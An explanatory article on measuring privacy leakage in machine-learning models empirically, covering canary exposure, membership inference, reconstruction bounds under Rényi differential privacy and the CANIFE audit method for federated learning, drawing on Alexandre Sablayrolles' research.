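# Alexandre Sablayrolles on measuring privacy empirically: canaries and reconstruction attacks

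## What do canaries, reconstruction attacks and privacy budgets measure?

A machine-learning model can retain pieces of its training data, and people who use the model can sometimes extract them. Suppose a company trains a text-completion model on its customers' emails, and one of the emails contains a credit card number. The company needs to know how likely the model is to reveal that number to a stranger. It can look for a mathematical guarantee from differential privacy (DP), which limits how much any single record can change the outcome of training. It can also have someone attack the finished model to see what they can extract. The two methods often give very different answers.

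Alexandre Sablayrolles worked on both canaries and reconstruction attacks as a researcher at Meta AI. In *Defending against Reconstruction Attacks with Rényi Differential Privacy* (Stock, Shilov and colleagues, 2022), Sablayrolles and three co-authors proved that training with added noise can protect a long secret even when the usual privacy figure looks too weak to be meaningful. In *CANIFE* (2022), Maddock, Sablayrolles and Stock built an attack to measure leakage in federated learning, where phones or other devices keep their data and send only model updates to a server. The page *Alexandre Sablayrolles* on dblp, a computer-science bibliography, also lists the 2021 paper on Opacus, a software library for training models with differential privacy, and a series of papers on Mistral AI's models, starting with *Mistral 7B* in 2023. Sablayrolles is among the contributors to *Timestral*, Mistral's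 October 2026 report on a family of forecasting models.

### Knowing a secret and finding it

Someone who already has the card number may want to find out whether it was in the company's training emails. Testing whether a known sample was in the training data is called membership inference. One simple method is to check how well the model predicts the sample, since models tend to do better on text they have trained on. Stock and colleagues call this approach surprisingly effective and cite a 2019 paper led by Sablayrolles as part of the evidence.

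A reconstruction attack is harder because the attacker does not have the number and must use the model to identify it among all the possible numbers. Stock and colleagues measure the difficulty by b, the number of bits the attacker does not know, so a blind guess succeeds with probability 2 to the power −b. A random ten-digit phone number has about 33 unknown bits. An attacker who knows the three-digit area code has only seven digits left to find, or about 23 bits. Membership inference at even odds involves a single bit.

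Membership inference is also more harmful for a cancer clinic's records, where being included is itself revealing, than for a dataset of millions of email users, where it reveals almost nothing. *Attaxonomy* (Cummings, Hod and colleagues, 2024), a classification of privacy attacks, points out that in many settings a successful membership inference may not be a meaningful breach, and that reconstruction is often closer to what people worry about.

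### Canaries

A developer rarely knows which secrets are in the training data, which makes it hard to check whether they have leaked. The developer can instead plant a made-up secret, called a canary, in the data and then look for it in the model. The method and the name, from the canary in a coal mine, go back to *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018). Its models were recurrent networks, an older design and tiny by present standards, but later work adopted the procedure.

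The researchers began with about five megabytes of financial news and added one sentence containing a social security number. The model they trained on this text had about 600,000 parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), too few to store the text word for word. Even so, when they typed the start of the sentence and the first two to four digits of the number, the model supplied the remaining digits.

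To turn this into a measurement, Carlini and colleagues took a fixed phrase such as "The random number is", filled in nine random digits, and trained a model on text that included the result. They then had the model assign a probability to each of the billion numbers that could have filled the gap, and sorted the list. The canary's position is its rank, and its exposure is

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank).

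A canary ranked first in a list of a billion has an exposure of about 30 bits. One in the middle of the list, where an unmemorised number would rank on average, has an exposure of 1 bit. In their example, the planted number ranked first, and the model rated it about fifteen times as likely as the second-ranked number, which differed from it by one digit.

Exposure predicted whether a canary could be extracted. With about 30 bits to find, a search algorithm always recovered the canary when its estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31. The estimate extrapolates from a sample of candidates, so it can exceed the true maximum. Carlini and colleagues also tested secrets that were already in the data. They trained models on the emails of individual employees of Enron, the failed energy company, and extracted three of the ten card and social security numbers they looked at.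 Memorisation started in the first pass through the data, so it did not come from training for too long, and standard remedies for overfitting failed to stop it.

The same test also gave a reassuring result for Google's Smart Compose, which suggests sentence endings to people writing email and was trained on billions of word sequences. A canary that appeared 10,000 times in the training data had an exposure of only 10. That ranked it in roughly the top thousandth of candidates, far too low for the search to find it.

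A canary measurement applies directly only to the canary, and whether it carries over to other records depends on the choice of canary. Carlini and colleagues advise planting text very unlike the rest of the data to approximate the worst case. Maddock and colleagues went further and used an optimisation procedure to design the canary.

### What a privacy budget promises

Differential privacy starts from a comparison. Take a dataset D, and a second dataset D′ that differs from it by one record, say the email with the card number. Training involves randomness, so each dataset leads to a spread of possible models. A training procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible outcomes,

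Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

S could be "all models that put this card number at the top of the list". Under the inequality, training on the email can then multiply the chance of getting such a model by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. The pair (ε, δ) is the privacy budget, and lower values mean more privacy. In federated learning, the two datasets usually differ by all of one user's data.

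The allowance δ has to be very small, because a procedure that published each record outright with probability δ could still meet the definition. In *Rényi Differential Privacy*, Mironov (2017) therefore repeats the standard advice to keep δ far below one divided by the number of people in the data.

When δ = 0, the privacy budget ε limits how much an attacker's odds can change. If an attacker thinks there is an even chance that a record was in the training data, studying the model can raise their confidence to at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). That limit is 73% at ε = 1 and 99.97% at ε = 8, which is practically no protection against membership inference. According to Stock and colleagues, budgets of 8 and above are common in practice because smaller budgets require more noise, which makes models worse.

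The same ε can still leave a secret hard to reconstruct. Cummings and colleagues cite a result that a reconstruction attack can succeed at most e^ε times as often as it would without access to the model. At ε = 8, that factor is about 3,000, so an attacker's chance of guessing a random ten-digit phone number would rise from one in ten billion to at most about one in 3.4 million. Cummings and colleagues criticize ε as "unitless, contextless" because it doesn't account for what the attacker wants to learn or already knows.

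### Clipping, noise and the running total

Most private training of neural networks uses DP-SGD, a modification of the ordinary training loop. Each step draws a random batch of examples and computes a gradient for each one, the list of changes to the model's parameters that would make it fit that example better. Ordinary training averages these gradients and applies the result. DP-SGD first clips them, shrinking any gradient longer than a fixed length C to that length. It then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ times C to their sum, divides by the batch size, and updates the model.

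Without clipping, an unusual example, such as a string of random digits, can have a very large effect on the model. Clipping caps each example's contribution at C, so the developer knows how much noise is needed to hide any one example. The ratio of noise to C, called the noise multiplier σ, sets the strength of the protection in a single step.

But a training run has thousands of steps, and each may reveal a little more about the same record. Adding up the ε of every step gives a valid total, but usually one that is far too pessimistic. Gaussian noise satisfies a whole curve of (ε, δ) pairs, and picking a single point at each step discards the rest of the curve.

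Rényi differential privacy (RDP), which Mironov proposed as a definition in its own right, keeps more of this information. Let P be the spread of outcomes with the record and Q the spread without it. For an outcome x, the ratio P(x)/Q(x) is how much likelier x becomes because of the record. The Rényi divergence of order α, for α above 1, is

D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · log E[(P(x)/Q(x))^α],

where E is the average over outcomes drawn from Q and the logarithm is natural. A larger α gives more weight to the rare outcomes that betray the record most clearly, and as α goes to infinity the measure becomes the worst-case ratio of DP with δ = 0. A procedure satisfies RDP at order α if the divergence stays under a stated limit for every pair of datasets that differ by one record.

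These limits are easy to combine across steps. When an attacker sees two steps, the ratios multiply and the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the limits at each order add. Mironov proved that this holds even when later steps depend on the results of earlier ones, as they do in training. With Gaussian noise, the limit is α/(2σ²) for one step and Tα/(2σ²) for T steps. A total limit of d at order α then implies (ε, δ)-DP with ε = d + log(1/δ)/(α − 1), and one can choose the α that gives the lowest ε.

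For example, if training takes 100 steps with σ = 20 and uses every record in every step, each step has ε of about 0.24 at δ = 0.00001. Adding these values over all the steps gives ε of about 24 and δ = 0.001. Adding the RDP limits first and converting the total once gives ε of about 2.5, with δ still at 0.00001. Real runs have an even lower ε, because each batch leaves out most of the records and an attacker cannot tell which. Software called an accountant keeps the total, and Maddock and colleagues used the one in Opacus.

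These limits also hold against reconstruction attacks that nobody has thought of yet. The proof already covers the trained model, so nothing an attacker computes from it can weaken the guarantee.

### Limits from above, evidence from below

An attack gives a lower bound on ε. Suppose that an attacker tries to tell whether a canary was in the training data, and let S be the set of models for which they answer yes. Under the definition with δ = 0, their rate of correct alarms can be at most e^ε times their rate of false alarms. If they detect the canary in half of the runs that contain it and raise a false alarm in 1% of the runs that do not, the ratio is 50, so ε must be at least log 50, or about 3.9. If someone had claimed ε = 2 for that training procedure, their proof or code would contain an error.

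This figure is an empirical ε. It has statistical error because researchers can repeat an attack only a limited number of times. Even a precise estimate is only a lower bound on the privacy loss. The theoretical ε from the proof is an upper bound, so the actual loss lies between the two.

Carlini and colleagues ran into a spectacular gap of this kind. They planted one canary in the financial news text and trained models on it with different amounts of noise:

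| Theoretical ε | Error on unseen text (test loss) | Canary exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 1.69 | 1.1 |
| 5.26 | 1.41 | 1.8 |
| 89 | 1.34 | 2.1 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1.26 | 2.8 |
| no DP | 1.17 | 31.0 (extractable) |

An ε of a billion guarantees nothing, yet the canary's exposure fell from 31 to under 3. That drop is too large to dismiss, but the small differences between the noisy models may mean little, since each exposure comes from a single canary.

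Part of the gap may come from a loose proof. Carlini and colleagues mention that better mathematics had already improved some guarantees by orders of magnitude with no change to the training, so the true ε of their models may have been far below the stated one. The attack may also have been weak, and a different canary or a better way of looking for it might have detected more leakage.

Carlini and colleagues also assumed a much weaker attacker than the one DP guards against. Their attacker queries the finished model and sees only the probabilities it returns. DP's guarantee covers an attacker who knows every record but one, and its step-by-step accounting assumes that the attacker sees each noisy update. Cummings and colleagues consider such an attacker far too strong, in many settings, to guide the choice of ε.

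Which explanation is right matters a good deal to the company with the card number. If the proof is loose, its customers are safer than the stated ε suggests, against any attacker. If the attack was weak, the low reading doesn't show that they are safe, because the next attacker may have a better attack. If the attacker had less access than the proof allows for, the customers are safe as long as real attackers have no more access than that.

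## Can a model keep a secret when its privacy budget is large?

A large ε can also overstate the danger, because the guarantee has to cover membership inference, which is easier than the attack the company fears. Stock and colleagues calculated how much protection remains against an attacker who doesn't know the card number and is trying to recover it.

### A limit on how much likelier a guess becomes

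Suppose the stranger has a procedure that takes a trained model and outputs one guess at the secret. Let p0 be the probability that the guess is right if the company leaves the email out of training, and p1 the probability if the company includes it. Both probabilities are taken over the randomness in training and in the attack. If the secret is ten random digits, p0 is 10⁻¹⁰. The leakage is the natural logarithm of p1/p0, so zero leakage means that training on the email did not help the stranger.

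A limit on leakage follows from Rényi differential privacy (RDP). Let P and Q again be the spreads of outcomes with and without the email, and consider only the outcomes in which the attacker names the right number. Their probability under P is p1, which is also the sum of the ratio P/Q over those outcomes, weighted by Q. Hölder's inequality, a standard result on averages of products, then gives

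p1 ≤ (E_Q[(P/Q)^α])^(1/α) · p0^((α−1)/α).

The average in the first factor is the one inside the Rényi divergence. If training satisfies RDP with a limit of d_α at order α, that average is at most e^((α−1)d_α), and so

p1 ≤ (e^(d_α) · p0)^((α−1)/α).

Stock and colleagues call this probability preservation. Taking logarithms and subtracting log p0 turns it into

log(p1/p0) ≤ d_α(α−1)/α + log(1/p0)/α.

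The inequality holds at every order above 1, so the bound is the lowest value over all α.

Like any RDP limit, the bound holds for every attack on the trained model. The attacker's prior knowledge, such as an area code, affects the bound only through p0.

The usual ε, d_α + log(1/δ)/(α−1), comes from the same RDP limits. When δ is set to p0 so that the two bounds can be compared, both terms of the new bound are smaller. Stock and colleagues get this smaller bound by limiting only increases in the secret's probability, whereas ε limits changes in both directions. They argue that decreases matter much less, since a thief gains little from a model that has become less likely to produce the card number.

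### A worked example

Take a run of T = 800 steps with a noise multiplier of σ = 10 and every record in every step. The RDP limit d_α = αT/(2σ²) is then 4α. The best order is then half the square root of log(1/p0), and the bound becomes

p1 ≤ exp(−(√log(1/p0) − 2)²),

as long as log(1/p0) is above 4. The figures below are calculations from this formula, not measurements.

| Secret | Chance of a blind guess | Highest possible chance of extraction | Bits that can leak |
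|---|---|---|---|
| 4-digit PIN | 10⁻⁴ | 0.34 | 11.7 of 13.3 |
| 10 random digits | 10⁻¹⁰ | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 21.9 of 33.2 |
| 16 random digits | 10⁻¹⁶ | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 29.3 of 53.2 |

The usual ε for this training run is about 17.6 at δ = 10⁻⁵, which sounds like no privacy. Setting δ to 10⁻¹⁰ for the ten-digit number raises ε to 23.2, slightly more than the 23.0 that corresponds to full disclosure. The new bound on leakage is 15.2.

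Membership is easy to detect here. *Optimal Membership Inference Bounds for Adaptive Composition of Sampled Gaussian Mechanisms* (Mahloujifar, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2022) proved that a run like this reveals no more about membership than one draw from one of two bell curves whose centres are √T/σ standard deviations apart. In the example that distance is 2.8, so if a record is equally likely to be in or out of the training set, an attacker could guess correctly about 92% of the time.

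Even for membership, calculating the limit on an attacker's advantage directly can give a much lower figure than converting it from ε. In one setting with ε = 4, Mahloujifar and colleagues limit the advantage to about 0.36, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is certainty. The earlier conversion from ε allowed 0.97. These figures are averages, so an attacker may still identify a few records with great confidence.

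Longer secrets leak more bits but a smaller share of their length, and the attacker's final chance of success falls. The limit on p1 is highest when b, the number of unknown bits, is 0, and short secrets are the most exposed. Stock and colleagues write at one point that the limit is "minimized when b=0", which is a slip.

The limits in the table are also for a single guess. An attacker who can check a million guesses at a ten-digit number would succeed by chance with probability 10⁻⁴, the same as for one guess at a PIN, and the limit rises to 0.34. The protection therefore depends heavily on how hard it is to check a guess. Stock and colleagues give the example of a phone number, which the attacker has to dial.

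### Testing the bound on language models

Stock and colleagues tested how close their upper bound on leakage is to the leakage that actually occurs. They trained an n-gram model, which predicts each digit from the digits before it, on a single random ten-digit string. They trained 10,000 such models to estimate the string's average probability, and compared the measured leakage with the bound for σ between 0.5 and 10. The measured leakage nearly matched the bound. This setup favours leakage, because the secret is the entire training set and is used in every training step, but it shows that the bound can hardly be tightened in such a case.

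They then fine-tuned GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Their canary was the phrase "John Doe's credit card number is" followed by 16 random digits. With σ between 0.3 and 0.5 and 186,000 training steps, leakage was negligible, so they made the test more sensitive by including the canary up to 280 times as often as ordinary text. A model trained without noise gave the right 16 digits a probability of 67%. With noise, even at σ = 0.3, the attack could not fully reconstruct the number, and leakage was smaller than the bound allowed. Private fine-tuning moderately reduced quality, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 45, against 38 without privacy.

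The model without noise also had no clipping, so the experiment does not show how much of the protection came from noise and how much from clipping. The GPT-2 results also rest on the assumption that retraining would barely change the secret's probability. Stock and colleagues checked this on the n-gram model, where at one noise level log p1 had a mean of −22.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. If those values follow a bell curve, the mean probability is about three times the median, a small difference when the probabilities span many orders of magnitude. It is less certain that GPT-2 is equally stable.

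### Computing a probability instead of waiting for the text

Stock and colleagues compute such small probabilities directly, a method they call lazy sampling. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. Generating text until the secret appeared would be infeasible, because a sentence with probability p takes on the order of 1/p attempts to generate.

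The calculation also works for top-k sampling, where the model draws only from its k most likely next tokens. If any token in a sentence falls outside the top k, the model cannot generate that sentence. The calculation does not cover attacks that start from random passages of web text, because the probability then depends on which passage the attacker picks.

Stock and colleagues applied lazy sampling to a model trained without differential privacy on a million samples of web text, and found that sentences the model had memorised were not always easy to extract. They judged memorisation by how much better the model predicted a sentence than a second model trained on other text. By that test, the model had memorised both a subject line about games-day rumours and a headline about an Antarctic solstice swim, the headline slightly more strongly. But it would generate the subject line about once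 in 4,000 attempts and the headline about once in ten billion. The headline's low figure applies only to this way of generating text, and another attack might still recover it.

Later researchers based a standard measure of memorization on the same calculation. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) calls a training text (n, p)-discoverably extractable if the model, given the text's opening, has at least probability p of producing the exact continuation at least once in n attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability p_z, the number of attempts needed is log(1−p)/log(1−p_z). A 50% chance of extracting the games-day line takes about 2,800 attempts.

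The 2024 paper also warns that the usual shortcut can underestimate extraction. This shortcut, used in reports on the Gemini and Llama models, takes the most likely token at every step and checks whether this produces the training text. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a framework for privacy audits, includes the probabilistic version, and *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) adapts it to models that recover tokens over a series of sampling steps.

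### How large ε can be

The worked example suggests that a developer can accept a larger ε when a secret has more possible values. Guo, Sablayrolles and Sanjabi (2023), in *Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, calculated how fast ε can grow with the number of values. Their attacker knows the whole training set except for one attribute of one record, which can take M values, and gets one guess at that attribute's value.

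They rely on Fano's inequality, a result in information theory under which nobody can guess a secret reliably from data that carry too little information about it. If all M values are equally likely, then

chance of success ≤ (I + log 2)/log M,

where I is the mutual information, the average amount the trained model reveals about the secret. An RDP limit at order 1 is also a limit on I. This order-1 limit, which Guo and colleagues also write as ε, can therefore grow in proportion to log M. For a ten-digit number log M is 23, so a limit of 10 keeps the attacker's success below 47%.

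Guo and colleagues illustrate how ε grows with log M, where M is the number of possible values of a secret, by equating ε = 1 for membership with ε of about 23 for a secret with ten billion possible values. At both points, however, their bound is essentially 1, so it doesn't rule out a perfect attack. The growth with log M is still useful at lower values of ε.

In one experiment, Sablayrolles and his colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on a single sentence that gave John Smith's credit card number as one token, drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,256. The attacker compared every token's log-likelihood before and after training and chose the token with the largest increase. At ε = 6, the bound on the attacker's advantage was close to 0.5. The advantage measured over 1,000 runs was well below the bound, and the researchers suspect that the general-purpose RDP step accounts for much of the gap.

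For long random secrets, Stock and colleagues' bound can be far stronger. In the worked example, where the order-1 limit is 4, the simple form of Fano's inequality limits the chance of extracting the ten-digit number to 20%, while Stock and colleagues' formula limits it to 0.04%. The limit on average information still allows a training procedure that reveals the whole number one time in six and nothing otherwise. Higher orders of RDP can rule out such a procedure because they give more weight to rare, revealing outcomes. Guo and colleagues also derive a version of their bound for higher orders.

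Probability preservation also underlies a more general definition. In *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) call a training procedure reconstruction-robust if no attacker has more than a chosen probability of reconstructing an unknown record to within a chosen error. Their limit has the same form as Stock and colleagues', with p0 replaced by the success rate of the best blind guess. It also covers approximate reconstructions, such as a slightly blurred copy of a private photo.

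Balle and colleagues recovered training images from small image classifiers. Their attacker knew every other training image and the model's starting parameters, and the attack failed without those parameters. Noisy training stopped the attack even at large ε. Conversely, they proved that a procedure must satisfy differential privacy if it sufficiently limits exact reconstruction for every possible pair of candidates. When only two candidates remain, reconstruction is as easy as membership inference.

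Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, obtained tighter limits by analysing the noisy gradients directly instead of using RDP. For the worked example, their formula gives 0.19 for the PIN, 2 × 10⁻⁴ for ten digits and 3 × 10⁻⁸ for sixteen, about half the figures in the table. The improvement matters more when the attacker has a short list of candidates. With ten candidate images and ε = 10, the RDP bound allowed a success rate of 100%, while the new bound was close to the success rate of their best attack.

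They also found that ε alone does not determine the risk. With ten candidates, 100 training steps and ε fixed at 4, the upper limit on the reconstruction success rate was about 0.20 when each step used 1% of the data and 0.35 when it used 99%. Their attacks achieved rates of about 0.15 and 0.32. A developer worried about reconstruction does better to calculate that risk directly than to infer it from ε.

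### Secrets that are not random digits

All these figures depend on knowing how easy the secret is to guess. A real card number is easier to guess than 16 random digits, because the leading digits identify the issuer and the last is a check digit. An attacker who knows the first six digits has only nine left to guess, which raises the worked example's limit from 6 × 10⁻⁸ to about 0.0015.

A model can also learn a secret from other records. The guarantee covers one record, so if the card number appears in several emails, removing one leaves the number in the data and p0 is already high. Stock and colleagues give a subtler example, in which training on "dog drinks water" makes a model more likely to produce "cat drinks milk" even if that sentence is nowhere in the data.

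*A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025) gives similar reasons why language models trained with differential privacy can still reveal sensitive data, and adds that some passwords, such as 123456789, are common. It derives limits for secrets that are more likely to take some values than others, including numerical passwords and personal details.

*Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) objects that reconstruction bounds limit the increase from p0 to p1, while the risk of extraction is p1 itself. This matters most for ordinary text, which a model may be quite likely to produce even without training on it. Stock and colleagues' bound also limits p1, but calculating that limit requires knowing p0.

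Two papers from 2024 criticise how reconstruction robustness treats guesses that would have worked anyway. In *Analysis and Measurement of Attack Resilience of Differential Privacy*, Guerra-Balboa, Sauer and Strufe (2024) imagine a medical model from which an attacker learns that smokers usually have cancer. The attacker can then guess a smoker's diagnosis even if that person's record was not in the training data, yet reconstruction robustness counts the guess as a success. They propose subtracting the attacker's success rate on people outside the dataset.

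*Data Reconstruction* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) describes the opposite failure. If half the images in a collection are copies of the Mona Lisa, a blind guess at some image in the collection almost always succeeds. A definition that compares every attack with the best blind guess then makes even an attack that recovers a private citizen's photo look harmless. The paper instead compares the attacker's success on the real dataset with the same attacker's success on a fresh one.

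Stock and colleagues' ratio largely avoids both problems because p0 and p1 refer to the same attack and the same secret. However, p0 can be hard to find. It is known exactly for a random number, but to estimate it for an ordinary sentence in a customer's email, the company would have to retrain the model without that email.

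## How does CANIFE measure leakage in federated learning?

In CANIFE, short for "canaries in federated environments", Maddock and colleagues calculate an empirical ε from how reliably an attacker can detect a canary. The method does not need p0.

### One round of training

Suppose the company leaves its customers' emails on their phones. In each round of federated learning, its server sends the current model to a selection of phones, called clients. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends back an update, the list of changes it would make to the model's parameters. The server combines the updates, uses them to change the model and starts the next round. In *Synthetic and federated*, Xu and Zhang (2025) say that Google uses federated learning with differential privacy for all the production language models that learn from user data in its Gboard keyboard.

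The emails stay on the phones, but an update can reveal what is in them. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) give the example of a keyboard model with a separate parameter for each word. An update changes a word's parameter only if the phone's owner has typed that word, so anyone who reads the update can list the words the owner typed. The server doesn't need the individual updates, because it only uses their sum.

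Bonawitz and colleagues therefore designed a protocol for secure aggregation, which lets the server learn only the sum of the phones' updates. Each pair of phones agrees on a random number, which one phone adds to its update and the other subtracts. If two phones hold 3 and 5 and agree on 7, they send 10 and −2. The server cannot work out either original, but the total is still 8. In the full protocol, every phone does this with every other phone for every entry in the update. The server can recover the sum even if a third of the phones drop out.

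Maddock and colleagues assume a different mechanism with the same purpose. The updates are added up inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that is meant to be inaccessible even to the server's operator. Meta's Papaya system works this way, as Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*. Their paper is about Google's newer system, in which phones upload encrypted training data and all of the training happens inside such hardware.

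The sum can still leak. If only one customer has typed an unusual word, the word shows up in the total. Each client therefore clips its update to a length of at most C, and the trusted hardware adds Gaussian noise before it passes the total to the server. If u_i is the clipped update of client i, the server receives

ũ = Σ u_i + noise,

where the noise has standard deviation σC in every direction. This is DP-SGD with whole clients in place of single examples.

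### What the attacker can do

CANIFE's attacker is a rogue client that takes part in training. It can choose its own data, and it uses a single canary as its entire dataset. It cannot send an arbitrary update, because Maddock and colleagues assume that the phone's security protects the training software from tampering. They also assume an honest server, whereas some earlier attacks require the server to send out a model altered to make other clients' data easier to recover.

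The attacker sees the current model before the round and the noisy sum ũ after it. It also has a design pool, a set of public data similar to the clients' data, which it uses to simulate "mock clients" and compute the updates they would send.

Differential privacy covers the worst possible update, even one that no real data could produce. Maddock and colleagues instead look for the worst data sample. They consider many earlier audits too generous to the attacker, for example because those audits assume it knows the rest of the training data. In *One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning*, Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues (2023) still call CANIFE's attacker strong. It sees every intermediate update, while most attackers have only the finished model.

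The company can use this attack to measure leakage by having its server simulate a rogue client. If the company has trouble detecting a sample designed to stand out, an ordinary customer's emails should be even harder to detect. A real rogue client would gain nothing by detecting its own canary, since it already knows whether it took part.

### Designing the canary

An update is a list of numbers, one for each model parameter, so it has a length and a direction, like an arrow. The inner product of two updates is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and it is zero when the updates are perpendicular, or orthogonal. A canary is easiest to detect when its update is orthogonal to every other client's, because then only the noise can obscure it.

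Let g(z) be the gradient for a canary z. The rogue client has no other data, so its update is proportional to g(z). The attacker computes the clipped updates u_i of the mock clients and searches for the z that minimises

L(z) = Σ ⟨u_i, g(z)⟩² + max(C − ‖g(z)‖, 0)²,

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product and ‖ ‖ is the length. The first term is zero when the canary's gradient is orthogonal to every mock update. On its own it would favour a canary with no gradient at all, which would leave the model unchanged. The second term prevents this by penalising any gradient shorter than the clipping length C.

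A gradient longer than C brings no benefit, because clipping shortens it to C. When Maddock and colleagues replaced C in the second term with a value more than 50 times as large, the attack became much less accurate, because the search made the gradient longer at the expense of orthogonality.

The first term is a practical substitute for a better one. If the clients' updates followed a bell curve with covariance matrix V, the canary that best separates the two cases would maximise g(z)ᵀV⁻¹g(z). For the largest model in the experiments, with about 11 million parameters, V would have over 100 trillion entries. Maddock and colleagues instead minimise g(z)ᵀVg(z), which they can estimate from the squared inner products without computing V. They also tried making the canary orthogonal only to the average update, but the attack was less accurate.

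Andrew and colleagues point out that in a space with millions of dimensions, a random direction is almost orthogonal to every client's update. Their canary clients can therefore send a random vector, while CANIFE's rogue client has to find data that produce a suitable one.

The attacker holds the model fixed and improves the canary by gradient descent. For an image, this means adjusting the pixels in small steps that lower L(z). If the model is a classifier, the attacker also has to give the canary a label.

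Text is harder because there is nothing halfway between one token and another. Maddock and colleagues use a method from *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021). The attacker keeps a table with a score for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the text. It uses these scores to draw random mixtures of tokens from a distribution called Gumbel-softmax. It then gives the model a weighted average of the tokens' embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. A small change in the scores now makes a small change in the loss, so the attacker can adjust the scores by gradient descent. At the end, the attacker uses the table to draw actual tokens.

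The 2021 paper used this method to fool text classifiers with passages that had to read naturally and keep their meaning. Maddock and colleagues drop both requirements because they want a canary unlike anything else in the data. One canary that began as a line of Shakespeare ended up containing "nothing bu; aZ empty box, sir, wQich in my lord's".

Designing a canary takes little computing power. On a 2020 MacBook Air, 2,500 steps took under three minutes for a small text model and just under ten for an image model. In a test without noise, 1,000 steps were enough for 95% accuracy and 3,000 for nearly 100%. Starting the search from random pixels instead of a real image made no significant difference.

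Each canary is made for one version of the model, so the attacker designs a new one for every measurement. This may not always be necessary, since *OptiFluence*, a 2026 paper on optimised canaries for image models, found that canaries designed for one model worked equally well on different, larger ones.

### Telling two bell curves apart

After the round, the attacker computes a score, the inner product of the noisy sum with the canary's own update u_c:

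s = ⟨ũ, u_c⟩.

The other clients' updates are orthogonal to u_c, so they contribute nothing to the score. If the canary was absent, only noise remains, and the score follows a bell curve centred at 0. If the canary was present, its update adds its inner product with itself, the squared length ‖u_c‖², which shifts the centre of the bell curve by that amount without changing its width.

Maddock and colleagues set C to 1, so the curves are centred at 0 and 1, each with standard deviation σ. An attacker who answers "present" whenever the score is above 0.5 would be wrong about 12% of the time at σ = 0.423 and 31% of the time at σ = 1.

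In practice a canary is never perfectly orthogonal to the other updates. Those updates shift its score by an amount that depends on who takes part in the round, which widens the curves and makes the canary harder to detect. Maddock and colleagues measured this effect on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, in a simple simulation where each of 50,000 clients held one image and 64 clients took part in each round.

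Without noise, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.006, so the canary was nearly orthogonal to the other updates. In a model trained with σ = 0.423, for an overall ε of 25, the standard deviation was 0.478. The increase from 0.423 to 0.478 would raise the attacker's error rate from 12% to about 15%. Each standard deviation comes from only about 50 scores, so some of that increase may be due to chance.

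### From error rates to a privacy budget

To measure the error rates, the company freezes the model and runs 100 practice rounds. Each round uses a different selection of clients and includes the canary with probability one half. Because the model is frozen, the test doesn't affect its final accuracy.

The attacker picks a threshold and answers "present" for every round with a score above it. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of rounds without the canary in which the attacker answers "present", and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of rounds with the canary in which it answers "absent". The empirical ε for the round is

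ε̂ = max( log((1 − δ − FPR)/FNR), log((1 − δ − FNR)/FPR) ).

The second expression comes from the limit that differential privacy sets on correct and false alarms, now with δ included. The first applies the same limit to rounds in which the attacker answers "absent". Maddock and colleagues set δ to 0.01, one divided by the number of trials. If both error rates are 10%, each expression equals log(0.89/0.10), so ε̂ is about 2.2.

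CANIFE tries every threshold and keeps the highest ε̂. A real attacker would have to choose the threshold in advance and would not get 100 rounds with the same canary, so in these respects the test is harsher than a real attack. But with 100 trials, the highest finite ε̂ is 3.89, no matter how much the round leaks.

This ε̂ applies to a single round. To estimate ε for all of training, Maddock and colleagues calculate the noise multiplier that would theoretically give the same ε in one round. For an ε̂ of 2.2, it is about 1.2. They enter this value into the Opacus accountant in place of the real σ for every round until the next measurement. The accountant then gives an overall empirical ε that the company can compare directly with the theoretical one.

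The accountant assumes that the server selects each client independently at random in every round. Andrew and colleagues object that real systems cannot do this. In Gboard's older system, phones could contribute only when they were charging and on Wi-Fi, and at most once in a set period, such as six days. Daly and colleagues report that when Google trained a Japanese language model on that system, fewer than a quarter of the available phones contributed at all. The overall figure depends on how the server selects clients over time, but the per-round readings do not.

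### What the experiments found

Maddock and colleagues trained models with an overall theoretical ε of 10, 30 or 50 on three benchmarks that simulate federated learning. The table shows the runs at ε = 50. Each measurement used 100 practice rounds.

| | CelebA | Sent140 | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Sort photos of celebrities into two classes | Judge the sentiment of tweets | Predict the next character |
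| Clients | 8,408 | 59,214 | 1,016 |
| Clients per round | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Training rounds | 2,550 | 8,895 | 510 |
| Measurements | 64 | 90 | 64 |
| Practice rounds | 6,400 | 9,000 | 6,400 |
| Test accuracy | 89.9% | 63.9% | 44.8% |

On all three benchmarks, the theoretical ε for a single round was four to five times the empirical ε. For CelebA, the overall empirical ε was about 6, compared with a theoretical ε of 50. The overall estimates varied little across five training runs.

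The overall gap on CelebA is wider than the per-round gap because randomly selecting clients protects them more when each round is noisier, so a lower measurement in each round reduces the total more than proportionally. The effect depends on the share of clients taking part. Maddock and colleagues think this explains why the overall results for Sent140, where the share is under 0.2%, differ most from the others.

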